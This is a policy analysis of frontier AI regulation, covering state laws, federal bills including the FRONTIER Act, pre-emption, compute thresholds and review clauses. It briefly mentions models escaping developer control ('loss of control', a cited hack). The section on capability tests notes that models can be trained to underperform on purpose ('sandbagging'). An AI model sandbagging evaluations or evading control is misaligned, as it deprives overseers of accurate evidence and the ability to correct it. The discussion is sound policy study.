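One state can revise another's approach when it writes its own law, as Illinois did with California's SB 53. California legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53 to reduce opposition, and Illinois included them in its own version less than a year after Newsom signed the bill. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the audits as something advocates of the earlier laws had been unable to get. No agency had yet published a yearly report under SB 53, so Illinois did not base the change on those reports. But the audits could give California and New York a useful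 comparison, because many of the same companies will face all three laws.

### A federal bill that gathers evidence first

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the clearest federal attempt to collect evidence before choosing rules. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data or the models themselves. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

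This is much more demanding than SB 53, but it sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a developer that cooperated could release a model that did badly in the tests. The Department would use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress, including possible licensing requirements, and would update its recommendations every year.

The Department would have 90 days to set up the programme, then about nine months for testing and writing before the first recommendations were due, 360 days after enactment. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. That allows time for the first plan and perhaps six updates, which would give Congress far more evidence than Utah's legislators had in 2025. But the sunset would end the testing regardless of the results. If Congress received alarming results and could not agree on a response, it could lose both the chance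 to regulate and its source of new evidence.

The bill also lets the Department propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but the definition takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it. Much like an ordinary law, the resolution must pass both houses and normally needs the President's signature. Unlike an EU delegated act, the Department's proposal would fail if the legislature did nothing.

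### The FRONTIER Act

The main frontier AI bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in July 2026. It combines disclosure with annual audits, and the very largest developers would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess whether they were controlling catastrophic risk well enough.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would fix one serious weakness in California's law by counting any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. Under the bill, developers would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack.

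The bill's provisions for using those reports are uneven:

- A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the rules on developers' safety plans every year and could update them without going back to Congress.
- The Under Secretary would reconsider the thresholds for coverage at least every two years and publish the reasons for the decision, but could only raise them.
- Congress would receive a yearly count of incidents from January 2028, with no duty on anyone to recommend changes.
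- The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report each year on the outside assessors and recommend ways to keep them independent.

The duty to publish reasons is valuable because it would show whether the Under Secretary had deliberately left a threshold unchanged. The restriction on lowering thresholds is harder to defend. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms, which allow developers to build dangerous models with less computation. Yet the Under Secretary could only raise thresholds to exempt more companies, and lowering them to cover more would need a new statute.

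The bill links evidence to action best in its rules for individual models. An outside assessor that found a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would ordinarily lapse within 45 days, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on the facts at the time. The Secretary would therefore have to look at fresh evidence to keep a final order in force, which neither Utah's repeal date nor the Hawley-Blumenthal sunset requires.

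Neither bill is close to becoming law. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the House bill as pending in committee, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 had reached the House floor. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Three senators, including majority leader John Thune, were also working on a bipartisan bill, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). People familiar with the talks said the main motive was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned about self-improving models.

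### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. Outside evaluators would register with the Department but would not need a licence.

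Critics argued that evidence of danger would be weaker and harder to act on than under the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, feared that passing a weak law now could prevent a stronger one later. This second objection matters especially for revision because Congress rarely returns quickly to a subject it believes it has settled, so a weak federal law needs a reliable way to be strengthened.

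Involving a court has some merit, because it would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked on the pretext of safety. But the FRONTIER Act already allows judges to review final orders, and it lets the government act first when time is short.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic also promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws, calling its wording "not precise enough".

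### What pre-emption would do to the state laws

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The word "new" could mean that existing laws would stand, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets of pre-emption.

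If courts agreed, developers would report incidents to the Under Secretary, and the three states could no longer require their own reports. California's Office of Emergency Services would have few reports left to count, and the state's Department of Technology would recommend definitions for duties the state could not enforce. New York's office would lose most of its power to add reporting duties. California's whistleblower protection might survive, because it governs how companies treat employees, not what companies disclose.

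States would still get some of the evidence, because their attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal incident reports. Attorneys general could also sue developers that broke the federal law. But the bill does not require anyone to pass the information on to state legislators, who could not use it to tighten these duties anyway. The programmes in Utah, Texas and Colorado would be largely unaffected, since the bill leaves states free to regulate how businesses and professionals use AI.

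The case for pre-emption is strongest for incident reporting. Serious incidents are rare, so one agency that sees all of them is more likely to notice a pattern than three agencies that each receive different forms. The federal definition of an incident is also wider than California's. Supporters also argue that a single standard would spare companies from following different rules in different states (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

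The argument that state laws create a patchwork is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three state laws have in effect created a national standard. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, so the largest developers can hardly avoid their laws. Conflicts between the laws could still grow as each state amends its own, and companies may fairly object that a few state legislatures are making rules for the whole country.

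The main argument against pre-emption is that it leaves only one legislature able to act. In the made-up example earlier, a six-link feedback loop closed about 26% of the time. If three states each had that chance, independently of one another, at least one loop would close with probability

1 − 0.74^3 ≈ 0.59

A single federal revision process would have to be more than twice as reliable as each state's to do as well as the states together. The states' real advantage is smaller, because they copy one another and react to the same news rather than acting independently. A change in one state is also not necessarily an improvement. But Illinois added audits without waiting for California to reconsider them, which no state could do under the FRONTIER Act.

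Some opponents of pre-emption are open to federal law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the best federal framework so far, but judged that its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good. In June, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law (The American Bazaar, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026).

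That earlier draft would have pre-empted state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act overrides a narrower set of state laws but does so permanently. Congress could usefully combine the narrower scope with the time limit. If it passed such a law in early 2027, it would have at least two yearly incident reports before deciding whether to renew the pre-emption in 2030. If Congress did nothing, the states could regulate again, so companies that wanted a single national standard would have a strong reason to help make the federal one work.

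## How should a compute threshold be kept up to date?

The FRONTIER Act lets compute thresholds rise but never fall. Whether this is right depends on what a threshold is for. If legislators want to cover only the leading models, the threshold must rise as companies train larger ones. But it must fall if they want to cover every model with some dangerous ability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation.

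The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) aims mainly at the leading models, as its instructions to California's Department of Technology show. But its findings acknowledge that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may require "additional legislation". Legislators therefore foresaw that a threshold following the frontier could miss dangerous models, and left the problem to a later statute.

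The EU AI Act's *Article 51* is less clear. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend this number by delegated act when necessary "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". It lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. More efficient hardware makes larger training runs affordable, which is a reason to raise the number, while better algorithms let smaller models do more, which is a reason to lower it. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities removes most of the doubt, since it refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore changes as those models improve, as in California. Article 51(3) sets no date for an update and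 lets the Commission judge when one is necessary.

### How fast a number goes out of date

Suppose that the largest training runs grow fourfold a year. The frontier then moves from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in

log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years

Suppose also that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. Two years later, a capability that once needed 10^26 FLOP needs only

10^26 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

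Published estimates are close to these assumptions. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, compares three estimates of efficiency gains. Epoch found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed fourfold.

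| Quantity | Yearly rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs, as assumed above | 4× | Tenfold growth in 1.7 years |
| Largest training runs, Epoch's estimate | 5× (4× to 6×) | Tenfold growth in 1.4 years (1.3 to 1.7) |
| Efficiency, as assumed above | 3× | 10^26 FLOP falls to 1.1 × 10^25 in two years |
| Efficiency, Epoch's estimate | 2.8× | 10^26 FLOP falls to 1.3 × 10^25 in two years |
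| Efficiency, Amodei's guess | 4× | 10^26 FLOP falls to 6.3 × 10^24 in two years |

By Epoch's figures, a legislature that sets a threshold of 10^26 operations today would need to raise it to 2.5 × 10^27 in two years to keep following the leading models, or lower it to about 1.3 × 10^25 to keep following a fixed capability. Those two thresholds differ by a factor of about 200.

These rates are hard for a yearly process like California's to keep up with. If the Department recommends a number in January 2027 and legislators adopt it in an ordinary bill, it takes effect in January 2028 and stays in force until at least January 2029. By then the leading runs would be 25 times as large as when the Department wrote its recommendation, so the Department would have to base its number on how large it expects those runs to become.

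Keeping a threshold tied to a fixed capability is harder still. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, that measuring algorithmic efficiency at the frontier would require prohibitively expensive experiments, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. A regulator could therefore misjudge the yearly rate of improvement and also miss the year in which it jumped.

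### What counts as computation

A threshold also depends on what developers must count. Erben and colleagues describe two methods. One starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × share of peak speed achieved

The other starts from the model. For a typical language model, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data:

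compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives an estimated training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives a slightly higher figure, 4.06 × 10^25. By the hardware method, Meta's 16,384 chips would have taken about 67 days to reach the first figure if each ran at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second.

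Estimates by the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, which is close enough to tell a small model from a large one but not to settle a dispute about a model near the threshold. The compute used in leading training runs doubles about every five months, so a factor of two equals about five months of growth.

Changing what counts toward a threshold can alter a law's coverage as much as changing the number. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that SB 53's compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two kinds of further training. An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's outputs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Such a rule can cover a model that took little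 compute to train but gets much of its ability from one that took a lot.

The largest gap concerns computation at the time of use, known as inference. A "reasoning" model can work through a problem at length before it answers, so a developer can get better results without a larger training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that all of them count training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. It also lists four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a model with frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold:

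- fine-tune a smaller model that already exists
- reuse components of existing models
- expand an existing model
- spend unusually large amounts of computation at the time of use.

This may already affect leading products. OpenAI used less compute for the initial training of GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If both estimates are right, GPT-5's initial training alone would not have reached California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but later training also counts towards the total and could have taken it over the threshold.

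Erben and colleagues would exclude inference from the threshold unless it forms part of training, because users decide how much compute a model uses when they run it. That is reasonable for ordinary customers, but less so for a developer that runs its own unreleased model internally at enormous scale. Adding all inference to the total would not work well either, since the same model can use little compute on one question and a great deal on the next. It would make more sense to test the model with the most inference compute its developer can afford.

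### How many models are over the line

Epoch AI's count, which runs to about mid-2025, lists 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch could not rule out another 22. Twenty-five of the 33 have numerical estimates, and only two of those exceed 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The other eight have no figure, so the true number above 10^26 may have been higher. Many developers don't publish enough detail for a direct calculation, and when Epoch infers compute from test scores instead, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

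The count must be higher by now, and forecasts are the best public guide to how much higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the total computation available for AI, estimated the share that would go to training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The calculation was run 1,000 times with varying assumptions. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a related method that began with investment in the largest training run.

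| Date | Source | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Epoch AI, count | 33, and perhaps 22 more | At least 2 |
| End of 2025 | Kumar and Manning, forecast | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| End of 2026 | Kumar and Manning, forecast | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| Start of 2027 | Epoch AI, forecast | – | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| End of 2028 | Kumar and Manning, forecast | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
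| Start of 2030 | Epoch AI, forecast | – | 235 (61 to 528) |

The forecasts fit the count fairly well so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast rises from 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 to 45 a year later, which implies about 34 in mid-2025, and Epoch found 33. This is not a fully independent test, because Kumar and Manning built their forecast on Epoch's database. Growth above 10^26 had barely begun by October 2025, when the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few models over that line.

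None of these figures is the number of models a law covers. Some developers don't sell in Europe or California, and it is unclear whether the EU would treat video generators as general-purpose models. But companies that modify someone else's model may take on duties of their own, which would add to the total.

Kumar and Manning also tested thresholds that move with the frontier. A rule covering every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model to date would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend, so a regulator could plan its staffing. But the rule depends on knowing the size of the largest training run, and Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies could time or shape their disclosures to influence the threshold. A rival's announcement could also change whether a smaller developer is covered. The regulator could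 limit this uncertainty by publishing a range for future thresholds in advance.

### The dispute over 10^25

Governments have been asking the Commission to use its delegated power to change the EU's threshold since at least the summer of 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states in September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

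Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, might benefit companies such as France's Mistral. Epoch lists Mistral's two largest models at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the present threshold. The increase would have taken 23 of the 25 listed models with numerical estimates out of the presumption, including GPT-4.

There was also a technical case for the change. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 because they thought 10^25 catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that officials could examine each one properly. If Kumar and Manning's median estimates for the end of 2026 are about right, the Commission's 36-person unit, which also has other work, would have roughly one employee for every two models above 10^25, but three for every two above 10^26.

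The best argument against raising the threshold is that algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI gives, a model trained today with just under 10^26 FLOP would be about as capable as one trained two years ago with nearly 8 × 10^26. That is more compute than the largest training run Epoch AI knew of when it compiled its summary, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26. Raising the threshold tenfold could therefore exempt models that would have been the most capable in the world in late 2024.

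That matters only if models of that ability have turned out to be dangerous. A capability may also become less worrying over time, as people build defences against it. The Act gives the Commission a way to find out how dangerous these models are, because developers of models above 10^25 must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. If those assessments consistently showed little risk between 10^25 and 10^26, the Commission would have a much better reason to raise the threshold than a forecast of its workload. Erben and colleagues similarly suggest that repeated evaluations showing minimal risk should count in favour of an increase. Raising the threshold first would cut off much of this evidence.

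The Act already lets a developer argue that its model does not pose systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold. The Commission's guidelines allow the developer to rely on evidence of the model's capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge explains. This reduces the effect of an outdated threshold but takes both sides time. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, often before training starts. With no model to test at that stage, it can do little more than compare its plans with existing models.

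In early 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' summary of an internal note, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the 10^25 threshold in the coming months. The Digital Omnibus left the threshold unchanged in July, and *Beyond Training* still listed it as in force in September. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act to change it by early December.

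Even if the Commission acted this month, the ordinary veto period would last until March 2027, about 20 months after the reports of French and German pressure. At Epoch's rate, the largest training runs would have grown about fifteenfold in that time, so the tenfold increase in the threshold under discussion would no longer match that growth.

### A precedent in export controls

The United States had a similar problem in the 1990s with its export controls on powerful computers. It measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, civilian buyers in countries including China, India and Russia could import machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual licence, while the limit for military buyers was 2,000. Manufacturers soon complained that ordinary business computers were approaching these limits.

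Congress tightened the controls in 1997, after American computers turned up at Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. Exporters had to notify the government before they sold any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to this group of countries. The President could raise that level, but first had to send Congress a report on whether such computers were available from other countries, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. The new level could take effect only 180 days after the report. In 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

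Presidents nevertheless raised the licensing limits often. For civilian buyers, they announced these changes:

| Announcement | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit changed five times in two and a half years, always upward, and ended up 27 times as high as in 1996. The usual justification was that faster computers had become too widely available to control. But a computer that could help to design a weapon in 1996 could still do so in 2002, so the increases reflected wider availability rather than reduced danger.

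The Government Accountability Office (GAO, then called the General Accounting Office) repeatedly criticised the evidence. In 1998 it found that a study behind the 1996 limits lacked empirical support for its conclusion that such computers could no longer be controlled. In 2000 it reported that MTOPS was an outdated measure, partly because a buyer could link many ordinary machines to match a restricted one. In 2002 it concluded that the President's report on the increase to 190,000 MTOPS focused on availability and did not fully address the matters Congress had specified.

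In April 2006, the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts floating-point operations and weights them by processor type. The change came more than five years after the GAO had called MTOPS outdated. Raising the limit was much easier, and had once happened five times in half that period.

The notice to Congress created a written justification that an independent office could check, though it did not prevent weakly justified increases. The EU has a partial equivalent, since a delegated act must state its reasons, but it has no counterpart to the GAO that regularly audits the evidence. An AI law could borrow the useful part of the American system by requiring published reasons, as the FRONTIER Act would, but omit the 180-day wait, because the compute used in leading training runs more than doubles in that time.

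### Alternatives to compute

Critics would rather rely less on compute altogether. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that a one-dimensional threshold departs from the technological neutrality of the rest of the AI Act. Brookings reports a worry that fixed thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", which would encourage companies to stay just below 10^26 FLOP or $500 million in revenue. The alternatives have problems of their own:

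| Measure | When it is known | How it goes out of date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Larger runs and better algorithms | Misses efficient models and heavy use of inference |
| Training cost | Roughly, before training | Cheaper chips, inflation and larger budgets | No agreed way to count costs |
| Company revenue | After the financial year | Growth of the industry | Misses well-funded companies with few sales |
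| Research spending | During or after the year | Growth of the industry | Companies can classify spending differently |
| Capability tests | After training | Models outgrow the tests | Models or developers can underperform on purpose |
| Designation by a regulator | Once evidence exists | Does not depend on a fixed number | Needs expert staff and can seem arbitrary |

Training cost and compute measure almost the same thing. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about $7 million in training costs, but warn that it is unclear whether the total should include failed experiments and researchers' pay. A cost threshold would become outdated a little more slowly than a compute threshold. Epoch AI finds that training costs at the frontier rise 3.5-fold a year, so they take about 1.8 years to grow tenfold, while training compute takes 1.4 years. The earlier text of New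 York's RAISE Act defined large developers by spending of $100 million on compute, but legislators replaced this with a test of revenue above $500 million, as in California.

Revenue works better as a supplement to a compute threshold than as a replacement, because it shows which companies can afford audits and reports but not which models are dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment notes that most of SB 53's requirements apply only when a developer exceeds both a compute and a revenue threshold. A company that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing would therefore escape most of the duties, however advanced its model. A threshold based on research spending would cover that company. In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying frontier AI rules to companies according to their research and development spending, rather than to individual models. Such spending also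 includes experiments and internal use, which a measure of the compute used to train one model leaves out.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about, but a regulator cannot test a model before it exists, so tests cannot give early warning. Results also depend on how testers phrase the questions, and failure does not prove that a model lacks an ability. Developers can train a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging". Erben and colleagues suggest combining many tests and using them alongside compute. That would fit the California Report's idea of compute as a first filter, with test results determining which models are subject to the heavier duties.

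Designation can cover models that fall below a threshold as it rises. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk whatever its training compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Erben and colleagues therefore think the EU can raise its threshold as frontier models use more compute, and lower it only as a last resort. Their argument holds only if the Commission uses this power. According to LexisNexis, the same note that made the threshold review a priority for 2026 gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk.

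California and New York don't give any agency the power to designate individual models for coverage. If they leave their thresholds alone, the laws will cover more models every year, but raising the thresholds to keep up with the frontier would leave no quick way to cover a smaller model that proves dangerous. A limited power to designate models, with published reasons and a right of appeal, would let the states raise their thresholds with less risk. Without it, a state that raises its threshold will stop receiving information about the models that, according to SB 53's findings, may become dangerous later.

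## Have review clauses and mandated reports changed laws in other fields?

Legislatures required reviews and reports in other fields long before they regulated AI. Researchers have counted the results, and most of their findings are discouraging. Agencies often complete the reviews and reports late or not at all, and a required review usually leaves the rule unchanged. But a few review requirements have led to large changes, most clearly in American air-quality law.

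### Ten-year reviews in the United States

The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 contains one of the broadest American review clauses. Section 610 requires federal agencies to review any rule that has a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small businesses or other small entities, and to decide within ten years of issuing it whether to keep, amend or repeal it. The agency must consider whether the rule is still needed, what complaints it has received about the rule, how complex the rule is, whether it overlaps with others, and how far technology and the economy have changed.

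Agencies have avoided this duty in several ways. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules*, some claimed that the statutes behind their rules affected small businesses but the rules themselves did not, so they had nothing to review. Agencies were also unsure whether amending a rule restarted the ten-year clock. American Action Forum's *The Failed Promise of Section 610 Reviews* blames vague definitions and the lack of consequences for agencies that skip reviews. Section 610 requires agencies to announce the start of a review but not to publish the findings.

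GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) provides the most detailed evidence on what such reviews achieve. It covers nine agencies that issued almost 60% of all final federal rules from 2001 to 2006. GAO questioned officials, searched published records and closely examined a small sample of reviews. The agencies reported more than 1,300 reviews over the six years, some mandatory and some voluntary.

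Mandatory reviews most often led to no change. None of the section 610 reviews by the Small Business Administration led to a change, and few of those by the EPA or the transportation and justice departments did. GAO also found that, of the 64 rule changes the EPA listed in December 2006, the agency had chosen to make 63 itself, for reasons such as a petition or new technology.

These figures do not prove that voluntary reviews work better. An agency usually chooses to review a rule because a company has complained or its own staff have noticed a problem, so the case for a change is already strong. Several agencies also recorded a voluntary review only if it led to a change, so nobody can calculate what share of voluntary reviews changed a rule.

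A mandatory review may also lead to no changes because the agency has already amended the rule. The Agricultural Marketing Service completed 11 section 610 reviews without changing any rules, but it had already amended nine of them "numerous times". Other agencies did little analysis. The Small Business Administration, for example, did none of its own if nobody commented on a rule. But a careful review can find problems that everyone has missed or accepted. The workplace safety agency found that companies had never used a standard for mechanical presses that it issued in 1988, because the standard required a validation they could not obtain.

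The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, was the main exception. A 1996 law requires it and other bank regulators to look for outdated or burdensome requirements every ten years. As a result, the corporation made at least four changes to its own rules, and the regulators together sent Congress more than 180 proposals for new laws. Congress then passed an act that reduced burdens in nine areas. It probably helped that the regulators had a narrow question, that they offered Congress specific proposals, and that an organised industry wanted the changes. The regulators had to look only for excessive burdens, so the reviews were likely to loosen rules.

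A later GAO study, which covered analyses completed by August 2013, found almost the opposite of the 2007 result. More than 90% of the analyses led executive agencies to revise, clarify or remove the text of a rule. President Obama had ordered agencies in 2011 to plan reviews of their existing rules, but they could largely choose which rules to examine, so they could pick ones they already wanted to change. The 90% figure also includes minor clarifications, and agencies estimated the savings for only 38 of the 246 analyses.

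### Do the reports arrive, and does anyone use them?

The yearly reports required by SB 53 and the RAISE Act may never reach legislators, because agencies often do not deliver the reports that legislators order. In 1981 GAO complained that nobody monitored the roughly 4,000 reports that federal agencies had to send Congress each year, so Congress did not know which ones were late.

Mandated reports are still poorly tracked. Since October 2023, federal agencies have had to deposit many of their reports in a public online collection. Congressional Data Coalition's *Who is complying with the CMRA* (2026) compared this collection with the House of Representatives' list of 3,297 required reports and found a deposit for only 266 of them, or 8%. Agencies may still have written the others. Some may have gone to a committee without being deposited, the law exempts some, and the matching was imperfect.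 The House list also has gaps, such as the Education Department's main yearly report on the condition of American education, which the department did deposit.

California's record matters more for SB 53 because the same state government has to produce and file the reports. CalMatters (2024) examined the 867 reports that agencies owed the Legislature between 1 January and 9 December 2024. State law requires agencies to file these reports with the Office of Legislative Counsel, but they had filed only 138, and 68 of those were late. That left 70 reports, about 8%, filed properly and on time. Some agencies said they had finished their reports but not filed them correctly, so the true delivery rate is higher.

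Ho, Karthik and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States* that California agencies may never have filed about 30% of the recurring reports they owe. The Stanford team used an AI tool to search the statutes of all 50 states for reporting duties, then compared California's duties with filing records. The number of reporting duties in California grew by roughly 400% between 2000 and 2025, far faster than the state's civil service.

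There is less evidence on whether anyone uses the reports that are submitted. Ho and colleagues found that some reports are downloaded only five times a year and others tens of thousands of times, and that downloads had no sensible relationship to cost. One report took 3,500 staff hours and cost more than $870,000. Downloads are a crude measure of use, since one reader on the relevant committee can matter more than a thousand elsewhere. But agencies also doubt the value of some reports, and four in Maryland recommended abolishing nearly 20% of their combined reporting duties.

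Legislators sometimes notice when information is missing. Assemblymember Cottie Petrie-Norris told CalMatters that late or absent reports made it hard to judge programmes, including homelessness programmes that had received billions of dollars. Governor Newsom's office replied that departments work with the Legislature to prioritise a high volume of reports. The first SB 53 reports will probably get attention, because AI is in the news and a new governor has promised legislation. The risk of neglect will be greater in several years if the subject has become routine and the staff who wrote the first reports have moved on.

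### How often the EU reviews its laws

The EU uses review clauses more systematically. The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) examined 133 reviews from 2013 to 2016 by the Commission departments for the environment, industry, home affairs and health. It also checked 34 laws adopted between 2014 and 2016 and found review clauses in 32.

The Commission was late with 69 of the 85 reviews whose timing the auditors assessed. The average delay was just over a year, and for full evaluations it was more than 16 months. The AI Act's first review was about nine months late, slightly better than average.

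Governments caused some delays by being slow to apply a law or send in data. But legislators also choose dates without a consistent idea of what a review should achieve. The auditors found one law that called for a full evaluation after three years and another that allowed ten years for a report on implementation. Commission guidance recommends at least three full years of data before an evaluation. For the AI Act's rules on the high-risk uses in Annex III, that much data will not exist until December 2030, 16 months after the evaluation of the whole Act is due.

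The European Commission did not evaluate many older laws. *Closing the regulatory cycle* (Mastenbroek, van Voorst and Meuwese, 2016) analysed 216 evaluations published between 2000 and 2012. By the end of that period, the Commission had evaluated only 33% of the major laws from 2000 to 2002, according to the study's figures as reported in *Ex-post evaluation by the European Commission* (van Voorst, 2015). A later count in van Voorst's dissertation, *Ex-post legislative evaluations in the European Commission* (2018), found that 58% of major laws from 2000 to 2004 had never been evaluated.

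Mastenbroek and colleagues also found that most evaluations happened because a law required them, and few because the Commission wanted to know the results. Review clauses therefore seem to serve their most basic purpose of getting laws examined. This is only a correlation, since legislators may add clauses to laws the Commission would have examined anyway. But the Commission has a reason to avoid optional evaluations, because a bad result could lead to changes it does not want.

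The quality of the evaluations varied widely. About three quarters contained clear recommendations, but only 52% studied a law's effects on society, and the rest dealt with matters such as whether governments had implemented it. Only 29% gave enough detail to be repeated. In the dissertation, the evaluations scored an average of 5.6 for quality on a nine-point scale, and those by outside consultants scored significantly higher than those by Commission staff. The problem seems to have lasted, since a more recent brief by the think tank Bruegel, reprinted in World Commerce Review as *Better regulation in the EU needs a fresh start*, describes the Commission's evaluations as weak and often badly timed.

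### What happens to an EU evaluation

The European Court of Auditors found that 79 of 88 completed reviews clearly indicated an outcome or next steps. But Parliament had reacted to only 17 of 77 reports within six months of receiving them, and the Council to 27. The auditors counted a reaction if the report appeared in the agendas or minutes of a committee or working party, so they could have missed later or less formal uses. Another study that van Voorst describes found that Parliament had used 34 of 220 evaluations to scrutinise the Commission, and was more likely to do so if the law was controversial.

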